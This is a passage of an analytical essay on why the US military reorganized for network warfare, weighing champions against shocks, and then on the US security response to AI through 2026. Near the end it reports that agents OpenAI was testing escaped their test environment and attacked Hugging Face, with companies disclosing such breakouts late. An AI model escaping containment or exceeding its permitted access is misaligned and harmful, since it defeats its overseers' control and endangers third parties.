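The Army has done worse with the related subject of information operations. White (2023), in *The Organizational Determinants of Military Doctrine*, describes four decades of largely unsuccessful attempts to write lasting doctrine on the role of information in conflict. By the middle of the wars that followed September 11, disagreements among the Army's own specialist communities had stalled the effort. The wars gave the Army strong reason to settle the question, but White finds that its internal divisions kept it from adapting, so shocks and urgent need were evidently not enough. One difference may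 be that Alexander was asking for trained people, whom an arguing committee could not supply. The comparison is only suggestive, because writing doctrine is a different task from setting up a career field, and information operations covers much more than computer networks.

### White's account and the other services

A single case can show that officers of modest rank are able to do this, but not how often similar groups try and fail, and Lonergan and Snyder do not claim that it does. Their interviewees were central figures in a project that at least partly succeeded, and such people tend to remember their actions as more planned than they were. Comparison with the other services provides some check on the argument.

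Air Force leaders tried something similar. Lieutenant General Robert Elder, the bomber pilot whom Moseley chose to prepare the new command, listed his first task as changing the view of cyber from a supporting activity to a fighting force. In 2009 the service reclassified its communications specialists as operators, but according to Moore, most of them kept doing support work at air bases. In her 2019 dissertation on the three largest services, White calls the change mainly a "semantic rebranding" of an existing career field.

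Specialists had little part in developing the Air Force's approach to cyber. Lani Kass, the strategy professor who led Wynne's task force, was proud that fighter pilots and weapons officers had developed it rather than communications officers. Only one member of the task force had real experience of cyber operations. The Army's new identity came from people who already did cyber work, which may be why more of it lasted.

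The Navy's push came from its chief, Admiral Gary Roughead. He revived the Tenth Fleet, a Second World War organization that had hunted German submarines without any ships of its own, and gave it the Navy's cyber mission. He picked Vice Admiral Bernard McCullough, who had spent much of his career on warships, to command it. In an oral history interview with the NSA (2011), McCullough recalled objecting that he could "barely" turn on a computer, and Roughead replying that this was why he wanted him. McCullough thought the Navy's code-breakers were already among the best in the world. He was far more worried about its networks, which it had built for administration but now used to command fleets.

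The Navy already had a strong body of code-breakers, so its leaders had less reason to create a new profession. They set up a separate cyber career field only in 2023, after Congress intervened. Outside intervention, which Lonergan and Snyder rule out as an explanation for the Army's cyber branch, therefore produced a somewhat similar result in the Navy nine years later.

White's broader theory of bargaining among groups within each service may explain these differences. She argues that a group's past experience limits the options it considers, especially when guidance from above is unclear, and that over time the service settles on an interpretation that fits its dominant culture.

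Much of the Army case fits this description. Alexander's request was vague, the founding order was brief, and the resulting branch was modeled on the infantry and artillery, with the usual Army promotion system. White's theory is less able to explain the break from military intelligence and the signal corps, because the officers' own experience lay mostly in those branches. That break seems to have required people who deliberately set out to make it. Lonergan and Snyder cite White's dissertation for much of what they say about the Air Force and Navy, so the two works are not fully independent, but they are mostly compatible. White's theory better explains why the founders failed to change the promotion system, while Lonergan and Snyder's better explains why the Army created a separate branch at all.

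No one knows whether the Army fights better as a result. Lonergan and Snyder suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that cyber operators isolated from the rest of the Army may plan operations badly suited to a wider campaign, or fail to explain to commanders what they can do. William Hartman, later the acting head of Cyber Command and the NSA, saw the problem early. As a colonel commanding the Army's first offensive cyber brigade in 2015, he said its operators had to "learn to speak infantry". Lonergan and Snyder think only a separate cyber service may resolve the conflict, but warn that its founders could bring the same problems with them.

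## Did champions or shocks cause the reorganization?

The table below applies the five tests to twelve cases between 1990 and 2018. One is a set of break-ins that had no champion.

| Case | Champion and formal power | Proposal already there? | Shock | Who decided, and whether he changed his mind | Result | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch break-ins, 1990–91 | None | No | Teenagers enter at least 34 military computers | Nobody | No joint organization | Nothing |
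| NSA authority to develop attack techniques, 1997 | Minihan; ran the NSA but could not order attacks | Probably | None | Cohen; new in office | Authority granted | Yes; basis of the later attack mission |
| Defensive task force, 1998 | Minihan and Campbell; could test networks and report | Yes, from 1997 | Solar Sunrise | Hamre and the services; no sign of a change | Task force with 19 posts | Yes, inside its successors |
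| FIDNet, 1998–2000 | Clarke; chaired committees, had no budget | Yes | None | Congress; refused the money | Abandoned | Only the idea, in Einstein |
| White House cyberspace office, 2001–03 | Clarke; could advise and coordinate | Yes, from January 2001 | September 11 | Bush; no sign of a change | A post and a strategy | Little; Obama created a similar post in 2009 |
| Attack planning under the NSA director, 2004–05 | Hayden; ran the NSA | Yes, from 1997 | None | Rumsfeld; staff persuaded him | JFCC-NW | Yes, as the dual-hat |
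| Air Force command, 2005–08 | Wynne; could give orders to his whole service | Yes | Nuclear weapons scandal | Wynne's successors; reversed him | Provisional command, then cancellation | A numbered air force |
| McConnell's initiative, 2007–08 | McConnell; could convene agencies and report on them | No detailed plan | Years of intrusions; Estonia, probably just after he began | Bush; changed after a briefing | Twelve funded projects | The projects, but not the task force |
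| Cyber Command, 2008–10 | Alexander; ran the NSA and attack planning | Yes, from 2007 | Breach of October 2008 | Gates; had probably chosen his goal already | Sub-unified command | Yes |
| Cyber Mission Force, 2012 | Alexander; could command teams but not raise them | Yes, his own | None | Carter; no sign of a change | 133 teams | Yes, with poor readiness |
| Army cyber branch, 2009–14 | Mid-ranking officers; none | Yes, from about 2009 | None | Odierno; not known | A separate branch | Yes, with the usual promotion rules |
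| Full combatant command, 2012–18 | Alexander, then Rogers; could only recommend | Yes, from 2007 | None | Congress, then Trump on Mattis's advice | Elevation in 2018 | Yes |

Six of the twelve cases involve no particular shock, and champions won lasting changes in all of those six except FIDNet. Quiet years therefore produced much more than studies and committees, which is hard to reconcile with the strict shock-driven account.

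The champions' formal power does not explain much either. Wynne could give orders to an entire service, but most of what he built did not last after he left. The Army officers got a new branch without having the authority to order its creation. It helped more to have staff who could already do the work, as the NSA's directors did, or new money to hand out, as McConnell did.

The shocks with the clearest effects, Solar Sunrise and the 2008 breach, concerned defense. Neither of the two decisions that gave the NSA a part in network attack, in 1997 and 2004, followed a known intrusion. Shocks may therefore explain most of how network defense came to Fort Meade, but little of how network attack did.

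### The argument for the champions

The argument for the champions is that intrusions happened too often to explain why the reorganization came when it did. The Dutch break-ins, Moonlight Maze and Titan Rain all came before 2008, and none of them led anyone to put attack and defense under one commander. But the intrusions were not equally alarming. *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing 2020), a dissertation on how militaries organize for network operations, reports that the 2008 breach was, as far as American leaders knew, the first time an adversary had compromised a classified military network.

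The next premise is that the proposals came first. For Cyber Command, the evidence is now stronger than it was with only Alexander's 2007 paper and Warner's dating of Gates's decision to October 2. Blessing describes a letter that McConnell, Alexander and General James Cartwright sent to Gates in early October 2008, recommending a full combatant command whose head would also direct the NSA. Gates largely agreed but told McConnell that a full command was not feasible. He had just spent political capital on creating Africa Command, the tenth combatant command, and an unwritten rule limited the number to ten. Alexander recalls that the first suspicious signs of the breach appeared on the classified networks around October 14, after both the letter and Warner's date for the decision.

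The last premise is that capable champions were scarcer than intrusions. Gates seems to have thought so. Early in 2009 he heard that Alexander had attended a briefing for officers about to retire. Gates believed few people understood the threat as well as Alexander did, so he called him, asked him to stay, and offered him the new command and a fourth star. Alexander was not retiring; the briefing was compulsory, and he had put it off several times. Blessing counts the rumor among the reasons Gates pushed for the command when he did. If he is right, fear of losing a champion affected its timing.

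Clarke's career is the hardest case for this argument. He was early, persistent and close to two presidents, and he still could not get FIDNet funded. If he failed because he lacked money and staff, as his defenders can argue, then being a champion was not enough. Alexander's record from 2012 to 2013 is nearly as hard a case. He had four stars and a plan, and Gates's closure of Joint Forces Command had reduced the number of combatant commands to nine, but Cyber Command was not elevated. Blessing found that many officers thought the command was too young, and that other commanders did not understand what it could do for them. He credits the later change to Glowing Symphony, the 2016 operation against the Islamic State, which gave doubters a concrete success. Carter's complaints about the same campaign weaken this explanation, although he recommended elevation that year.

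### The argument for the shocks

Advocates of the shock-driven account can point out that the NSA made much the same argument, backed by much the same expertise, under three directors between 1997 and 2008.

Those who credit the shock can point out that network defense stayed outside the NSA in 1997 and again in 2004, and that Gates gave it to Alexander, the NSA's director, within weeks of the 2008 breach. They can argue that champions who were there throughout cannot explain the change, so the breach must have caused it.

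Gates also replaced Rumsfeld between 2004 and 2008, so the breach was not the only change. To credit the breach with the reorganization, one has to show that Gates would otherwise have left network defense with DISA, and the October letter and Warner's date both suggest he would not have.

Several shocks also had little effect on reorganization or hindered it. Moonlight Maze changed less than Solar Sunrise, September 11 did little for Clarke's program, and the Air Force's nuclear scandal helped end Wynne's command. Estonia, which suffered the best-known cyberattack of the period, put network operations under a unit of a signals battalion in 2009 and did not establish a cyber command until 2018, according to Blessing. Blessing's count leaves out Estonia's volunteer reserve unit.

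Champions also produced some of the shocks. Minihan proposed the network attack in Eligible Receiver. The 2008 malware was found by a team that the NSA had set up two years earlier to look for such things. Blessing, relying on Fred Kaplan's book, describes how McConnell won over members of Bush's cabinet. He would hand a secretary a memo the secretary had written the week before and explain that Chinese hackers had stolen it from the secretary's computer and that American intelligence had taken it back from the hackers' computers. Many promptly scheduled a full briefing. The theft was real, but McConnell chose when and how the secretaries learned of it.

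### Shocks that speed up and select

In a combined account, champions prepare proposals, and a shock then speeds up the choice and improves one proposal's chances over the others. This account fits the decisions of 1998 and 2008 well.

The dates roughly fit the claim that shocks speed up reorganization. The defensive task force opened about thirteen months after the services first discussed options, with Solar Sunrise in between. Cyber Command took about two years from Alexander's paper to Gates's directive, with the 2008 breach in between. Without a shock, the Army branch took about five years, the attack mission seven, and elevation to a full command about ten. The exception is the Cyber Mission Force, which Carter approved within a year of Alexander's public complaints about the shortage of people, although no particular intrusion had prompted it. The sample is tiny, and the shocks may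 have come when proposals were already nearly ready.

There is less evidence that shocks determine which option is chosen. In 1998 the task force went to Washington because DISA's director offered it space in an operations center, not because of the hacking by teenagers in California. The 2008 breach did help one candidate, Alexander. By Blessing's account, Admiral Mullen held a teleconference on October 27 to find out who was in charge. Chilton said he should lead because the defensive task force reported to him, but when Mullen pressed him for a plan, Chilton deferred to Alexander. Blessing concludes that the breach and the repair convinced Gates to have one officer run both the NSA and the new command. The October 2 statement, as Warner reports it, had already settled the command's status and its leader's rank but did not name the leader. So the breach may explain the dual-hat arrangement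 even if it was not the reason for the command.

The combined account does not cover every case in the table. The attack mission, the Army branch and the mission force all had champions and no shock, but each had another opening, such as a persuadable secretary or Alexander's demand for people. Kingdon's policy windows allow for such openings. But if any favorable circumstance counts as an opening, someone can find one behind every success, and the theory explains nothing. To be testable, the combined account must count only events that have a date and that the decision-maker knew about.

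Some evidence would refute it, or at least damage it badly:

- A record showing that Gates was opposed or undecided in mid-October 2008 would mean that the breach changed his mind, which is what the shock-driven account claims. The minutes or memo behind Warner's date would be the best place to look.
- A reorganization that followed a shock and whose central feature nobody had proposed would show that shocks can do without prepared plans. McConnell's initiative comes closest, since he had no detailed plan when Bush asked him for one, but a briefing seems to have prompted Bush's request.
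- An earlier breach as grave as the one in 2008, kept secret until now, which came when a secretary already favored a plan and which nonetheless sped up nothing, would count against the claim about speed. So would more cases like the Cyber Mission Force.

### What the evidence can support

Much of the record comes from the champions themselves, in Hayden's and Gates's memoirs, Hathaway's essay and Alexander's retellings. The command's own historian wrote the main institutional account.

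Later accounts rely on the same witnesses more often than their notes suggest. For the events of 2008, Blessing draws on Gates's memoir, Kaplan's book, recorded interviews with McConnell, Alexander and Lynn, and his own interviews with Rogers and an unnamed Defense Department historian, who may be Warner. When his account agrees with Alexander's, Alexander is often the source for both. Small differences remain. Blessing writes that the NSA found and fixed the breach in 22 hours, while Alexander said in 2026 that it took 42, and Blessing dates Gates's order to November 11, a day earlier than the memo that Inside Defense obtained. Neither difference matters much, but they show that even well-documented details can vary between accounts.

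Secrecy probably makes the record overstate the champions' role, because a general can describe his own foresight in a memoir but may not be able to describe the intrusion that frightened him. Still-classified breaches from before 2008 may have influenced Gates.

There are also few known failures to study. Clarke's network and Wynne's command failed in public, where reporters and graduate students could find them. A colonel whose proposal died in a working group in 1999 would have left no such record. Including more of these cases would very likely make champions look less effective, because it would add attempts but no successes.

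The best evidence was written at the time by people who did not know the outcome. It includes Black's 1997 essay, the 2004 NSA newsletter, Strategic Command's February 2008 plan and the articles that Army officers began publishing in 2010. These documents are fairly good evidence that proposals came early. They are much weaker evidence of what changed a secretary's mind, and there are few sources on that question other than the memoirs.

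### Slayton's objection to the "wake-up call"

In *Making Cyber Warriors Emerge*, an adapted version of her history, Slayton also objects that the story of successive wake-up calls, which originated among Defense Department insiders, treats the military's vulnerability as something that came from outside. Much of that vulnerability came from the department's own choices. The department had roughly 500 microcomputers in 1980 and more than 36,000 in 1985, most of them without built-in security features. By about 2000, the Navy had 28 commands building and running their own systems. The people who maintained the networks had generally received little or no security training.

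In 1999, Air Force analysts reviewed the previous year's "root" intrusions, in which an intruder gains full control of a computer. Most had succeeded because someone had ignored security policy or a published warning, and the analysts could classify only 13 percent as definitely unpreventable.

If most break-ins came from poor upkeep, the obvious remedy was better upkeep: training, software updates and stronger passwords. Leaders did some of this, but they gave more prestige to organizations that found and fought intruders. The shocks did not determine that choice, because someone had to interpret them, and the people best placed to do so were mostly in signals intelligence.

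Slayton argues that these experts raised their status by persuading the military to see their work as warfighting. They borrowed the language of combat, staged exercises, and collected statistics on break-ins. Recorded incidents rose along with the number of computers on the internet, and Slayton notes that experts could use the figures to argue for more resources. Maintenance gained much less status than work aimed at an adversary.

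This helps explain two results that neither champions nor shocks explain well: the refusal to put a support agency in charge of the 1998 task force, and the Army specialists' success in getting their own branch. It also accounts for the Defense Department's failure to secure its own networks, which the table leaves out. In 2015, after two decades of alarms and five years of Cyber Command, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs traced roughly 80 percent of incidents to poor user practices, poor network and data management, and poor network design. A department plan that year called the networks "not defendable", and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office found serious gaps in the programs meant to fix them.

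Her explanation accounts less well for who won. Wynne's Air Force made the most explicit claim that cyber was a form of combat, but it lost the mission to an intelligence agency whose 2004 argument was about access and skill. A slow rise in status also doesn't explain why Gates acted in 2008 and not in 2006. Slayton's account is best read as a correction to both the champion and the shock explanations. It describes the terms in which champions had to make their case, and it shows that a break-in could support more than one remedy.

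### Sixty-one countries

Blessing's count of cyber forces worldwide casts doubt on the assumption behind nearly everything so far, that the United States needed either a champion or a shock. He defines a cyber force as an active-duty military organization with the capability and authority to direct network operations for strategic ends, and he looked for one in each of the 172 UN members that had an active military. Seven had a cyber force in 2000 (the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Greece and Thailand), ten by 2007, 25 by 2010 and 61 by 2018.

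Few of these countries can owe their cyber forces to Minihan, Alexander or Gates. They may have had champions of their own, which we can't tell from a count of countries, but a military didn't need any particular American to take up network operations. The United States was rich and dependent on computers, so it would very probably have built some kind of cyber organization without the six officials in this history.

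The count of 61 countries is a limited test because the countries are not independent cases. Kostyuk (2024), in *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, studied how states began to develop military cyber capacity between 2000 and 2018 and found that threats alone could not account for the spread. Allies that already had the capacity helped partners get started, because weak partners made the whole alliance vulnerable. Some of the 61 may therefore have followed an American lead that American champions had helped to create. Her result also weakens the shock-driven account, since a country can start building because an ally offers help rather than because it was attacked.

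Individuals could still have influenced the form of the reorganization, since Blessing found no dominant model. By 2018, 33 of the 61 countries had put network operations in communications, logistics or intelligence organizations, 11 had given them to a single service and 17 had shared them among services. Only ten had a joint command that reported directly to the top civilian defense official, as Cyber Command has since 2018. China and Germany created separate services, an option that American officials considered in 2008 and rejected, partly because it would have needed new legislation.

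Blessing's theory is that these differences depend partly on the size of a military, not only on its champions. In a large military, many organizations can block or claim a new mission, so its advocates first secure a place in the bureaucracy and build capability afterward. Smaller militaries tend to do the reverse. The American path, from a task force of 19 to a sub-unified command to a full command, fits this theory, so Alexander's two-stage plan looks less like personal insight than like what any sensible officer in a large military would have proposed.

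However, he did not test individuals as a rival explanation, and his theory doesn't explain everything. By his own scoring, it has only mixed success explaining the choice of a sub-unified command in 2008, which he thinks owed more to the military's habit of working jointly and to the unwritten limit of ten commands. None of the explanations he tested explains why the command started in 2010 instead of 2009, a delay he attributes mainly to the change of president. The size of the American military also doesn't explain why one officer should run both the command and the NSA. That arrangement had identifiable advocates, a letter and a secretary who accepted it, so individuals deserve more credit for it than for any other feature of Cyber Command.

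### The Space Force as an outside check

In December 2019, Congress created the Space Force, the first new American military service in more than seventy years. In *A Political History of the United States Space Force*, Garretson (2025) asks why this happened then and not earlier. He traces the process from 1993 to 2019, using congressional testimony, archives, press accounts and more than sixty interviews, and compares three explanations: foreign threats (above all China's growing space capabilities), bargaining among government organizations, and policy entrepreneurs.

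Garretson finds that no single explanation is enough. Concern about China created background pressure but did not settle what kind of organization to build. Air Force leaders resisted strongly, while members of Congress pressed for reform. He calls the entrepreneurs "indispensable". This network of Air University faculty, former defense officials, and congressional and White House staff kept the idea alive through decades of failed attempts, then tied a workable proposal to fears about China and to a president's political agenda.

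As in the cyber cases, the proposal was much older than the decision, and outside pressure did not determine what form the reorganization would take. But Garretson describes a worry that grew over years and a president who wanted something done, with no single alarming event comparable to the 2008 breach. This case supports the view that champions need an opening, but weakens the narrower claim that the opening has to be a shock.

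The comparison is also a reason not to give champions too much credit. The Space Force's advocates argued for it through four administrations and failed in most of them, so persistence alone cannot explain why they succeeded in 2019. Garretson, too, relies heavily on interviews with officials, some of whom may have helped bring about the result they described.

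## Champions and shocks in the US security establishment's response to AI, 2017–2026

Enough time has passed to judge the reorganization for network warfare, but it is too early to judge the response to AI, because some of the bodies that matter most are only a few months old. Applying the same tests to AI also requires distinguishing adoption from preparation for transformative AI, which mattered less in the cyber cases. A security agency adopts AI when it uses it for work it already does, such as sorting images, drafting reports or searching for software flaws. It prepares for transformative AI when it forecasts what later systems could do, protects them from theft, plans for an enemy that has them, or decides who acts when one escapes its owner's control. The two overlap, since an agency that never uses AI will understand it poorly, but almost everything that champions won between 2017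 and 2022 was adoption.

### Robert Work and Project Maven

Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defense in 2014, was the main advocate of the "third offset", a strategy of using AI and autonomous machines to make up for the growing strength of the Russian and Chinese militaries. The deputy secretary runs the department day to day and has a large say in its budget, so Work could order changes that NSA directors had to request.

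On April 26, 2017, Work signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, soon known as Project Maven. Its first job was to train software to recognize objects in drone video from the war against the Islamic State, because analysts had far more video than they could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, an Air Force intelligence officer, oversaw the team, and Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps ran it. By the end of the year, the team's software was in use in the Middle East.

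Work left in July 2017, less than three months after signing the memo, but the project continued. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract. Other companies, notably Palantir, took over from Google, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, later took charge of much of the project. Work had chosen a narrow problem that commanders already complained about, and he left it with officers who wanted to solve it.

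Shanahan then led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department set up in 2018 to spread AI beyond imagery. In 2022 the department folded the center into a new Chief Digital and AI Office. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*, the merged organizations brought more than 20 working groups and governance forums. The new office replaced a three-star-level steering group with a four-star-level council. Greg Allen, a former strategy director of the center, welcomed the change but asked which issues the council would decide rather than only advise on. In 2025 the department moved the office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

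No sudden event prompted Project Maven, although the war supplied the need. In that respect it resembles the NSA's acquisition of the attack mission.

### Eric Schmidt's commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Work was vice chairman. The commission could only make recommendations, but its staff wrote many of them as draft legislation that a sympathetic member of Congress could put straight into a bill.

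Congress adopted some of the National Security Commission on AI's recommendations before the commission published its final report in March 2021. The defense act for fiscal year 2021 put the Joint AI Center under the deputy secretary of defense and allowed the secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology that would include the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In 2022, Congress approved the subsidies for chip factories that the commission had called for, though many others had also lobbied for them. Congress did not create the academy for digital civil servants that the commission wanted, and no president set up its proposed technology council under the vice president.

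The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt founded a private group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to keep making its case. Critics objected that Schmidt, who invested in AI companies, had a financial interest in what he recommended, as they had with McConnell. The commission's best-known goal, a military that would be "AI-ready" by 2025, was about adoption. The steering committee was the proposal closest to preparation, but Congress had made it optional, and the authority for it lapsed in 2024.

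### Paul Nakasone's center at the NSA

In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced an AI Security Center at the NSA. The center would help national security agencies and defense companies protect the AI systems they used. He could set it up with existing staff because it consolidated work the NSA was already doing. The announcement came ten months after the release of ChatGPT, which may have influenced its timing.

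Nakasone retired in February 2024 and later joined OpenAI's board. In October 2024, President Joe Biden ordered the NSA, acting through its AI Security Center, to develop fast, classified tests of how much AI models could help with cyberattacks. Congress wrote the center into law that year. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare.

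The center continued after its founder, Nakasone, left and after the White House changed parties. Its focus also moved from adoption toward preparation, since the new guidance covers technology that private companies own and foreign governments want. Biden's staff and Congress did the most to change its purpose.

### The steering committee on future AI

In the same act, Congress returned to the idea of a steering committee and this time required one. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, had introduced a bill on July 31, 2025, for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the mental work people do, though Congress did not define it. The bill's text already set the deadline that became law, April 1, 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2025). DefenseScoop (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators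 included the committee in their compromise bill that December, under the vaguer name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

The provision became law on December 18, 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the full text. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are to be co-chairs. The members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the head of the Chief Digital and AI Office. Their duties include:

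- writing a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AGI
- forecasting the technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
- assessing how adversaries might develop and use AGI, and devising ways to defend against it
- working out how advanced AI would affect commanders, including whether people could override it

The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on December 31, 2027.

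The committee is the first body in this history with a legal duty to plan for AI that does not yet exist. It is unclear whether it is doing so. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the department had set up the committee on time or that the committee had met, though the department does not have to announce either. They note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due. They think its busy members may be tempted to send subordinates, who would draft a report that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements.

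Rounds could put the committee into law, but he could not make the deputy secretary care about it. The committee has a few supporters outside the Pentagon. On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about its importance (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reported that Banks wanted the committee to examine China's security practices and what sabotage of the most advanced models might look like. He also asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. In June a House member filed an amendment that would give the Chief Digital and AI Office a standing "AGI Preparedness Initiative" (House Rules Committee, 2026). None of these efforts comes from a Pentagon official with a stake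 in the result like the one Alexander had in Cyber Command.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The first two public shocks led mostly to adoption and to a ban. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Task Force Lima to study how the military could use such systems and what could go wrong. The department closed it in December 2024 and replaced it with a small unit to put the technology into use quickly.

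In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at what seemed a much lower cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. This was a sudden, public shock from the country that American planners worried about most. Yet its clearest effect on the security agencies was to keep DeepSeek's software off their computers. According to Legis1's summary, one provision of the 2026 defense act bars the Defense Department from using AI from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and names DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Another orders the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. These measures protect the agencies' data but don't address the possibility that China might reach transformative AI first.

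DeepSeek may also have had a slower effect on legislation. Rounds introduced his bill six months later, and Congress told the committee to assess adversaries' progress toward AGI. But Schmidt's 2021 report already centered on concern about Chinese AI, so DeepSeek at most added urgency to an old worry.

### The shocks of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event or decision | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders regular measurements of how fast the Defense Department deploys AI | Adoption |
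| April | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | Shock |
| May | Defense Department announces agreements with seven companies for AI on classified networks | Adoption |
| June 2 | Trump signs an order on AI and security | Both |
| June 5 | Trump orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies faster | Adoption |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Shock |
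| September 29 | Company leaders sign the White House accord | Preparation, voluntary |
| October 4 | Trump names Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force | Mainly preparation |
| November 12 | The force discusses the reporting of AI incidents | Preparation |

At the start of the year, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was concentrating on speed. In a January 9 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. The department's account of a speech he gave at SpaceX that month describes a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the research and engineering office, which can waive rules not set by statute and take other obstacles to the deputy secretary. Hegseth said the department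 would now treat obstacles to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks".

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first shock of the year. Because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company limited access in April to selected organizations so that they could repair their own systems first. Hayden's and Alexander's operators had always needed such flaws, so the NSA already understood why they mattered.

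Trump signed his order on AI and security on June 2. It was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22, according to Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. In the White House's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump called for a clearinghouse, run with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, to coordinate the search for software flaws and get patches out in order of priority. He also told the government's personnel office to recruit more cybersecurity specialists. The Federal Register (2026) version gives the body that sets security rules for the government's most sensitive systems 30 days to make the cyber defense of those systems a priority.

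The order also created a voluntary program for testing new models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, the Treasury and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models belong to the most advanced class.

The timing and contents of the order fit the shock-driven account, because a clearinghouse for software flaws was an obvious response to a model that finds them. The testing program fits the combined account better. In 2024 Biden had told the NSA to develop classified tests, and Nakasone had already set up a center there that could do it. The events of the spring probably revived and enlarged a plan that already existed.

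In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar breakouts. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the companies often disclosed them weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. The companies had a good deal of control over who heard about an intrusion and when, as the NSA's directors had in the 1990s, and government officials were now among those being informed.

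### The White House accord

More than two months passed between the breach and the government's main response. Trump dismissed most of the warnings. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea. On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI. Company leaders were thus acting partly as champions, though it was unclear how much they were asking of the government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's first AI adviser, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to an NPR report carried by KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

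On September 29 Trump met the leaders of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, and they signed a voluntary accord. It supports outside auditors, as well as safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended behavior by the models. Trump called it "morally binding".

The same day he signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order, as described in ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official letters, reports and public statements. Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the service's equipment, accordingly published a "Data and Super Intelligence Strategy" for cataloging data, training staff and giving them approved software. The rule makes official documents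 a poor guide to whether an agency is preparing for anything, because an office that buys a chatbot and one that plans for the loss of control over a powerful system now have to use the same phrase.

### Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump had said in September that he would create an AI force modeled on the Space Force, but the result was much smaller. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force whose other members were Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

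Clayton holds the post from which McConnell organized his cyber program in 2007, but his background is different. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes him as a corporate lawyer who helped found his firm's cybersecurity practice, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as the federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He had been intelligence director for only two months. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report, notes that he had no background in the technology industry.

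In September, Clayton had called superintelligence a national security issue and rejected a pause because other countries would continue. The day before Trump announced his appointment, he told The Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that being first would put the country in a better position to deal with the other risks. His argument gives a reason to prepare, but he had not pushed for any particular proposal before he got the job. By the definition used so far, he is an official whom the president assigned to the subject, and he may or may not become its champion.

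*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force first met on October 15 and adopted its charter. It set up three committees, according to *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, a Reuters account published by CNA. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group to carry out the accord. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, leads a study of the risks. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

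The Financial Express reports that the force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, but according to the White House account relayed by Reuters, the group itself was established for 120 days. Counted from the first meeting, the period would end on February 12, 2027. Either way, the force is a temporary committee of officials who have other full-time jobs, and it is less permanent than the task force McConnell set up in 2008.

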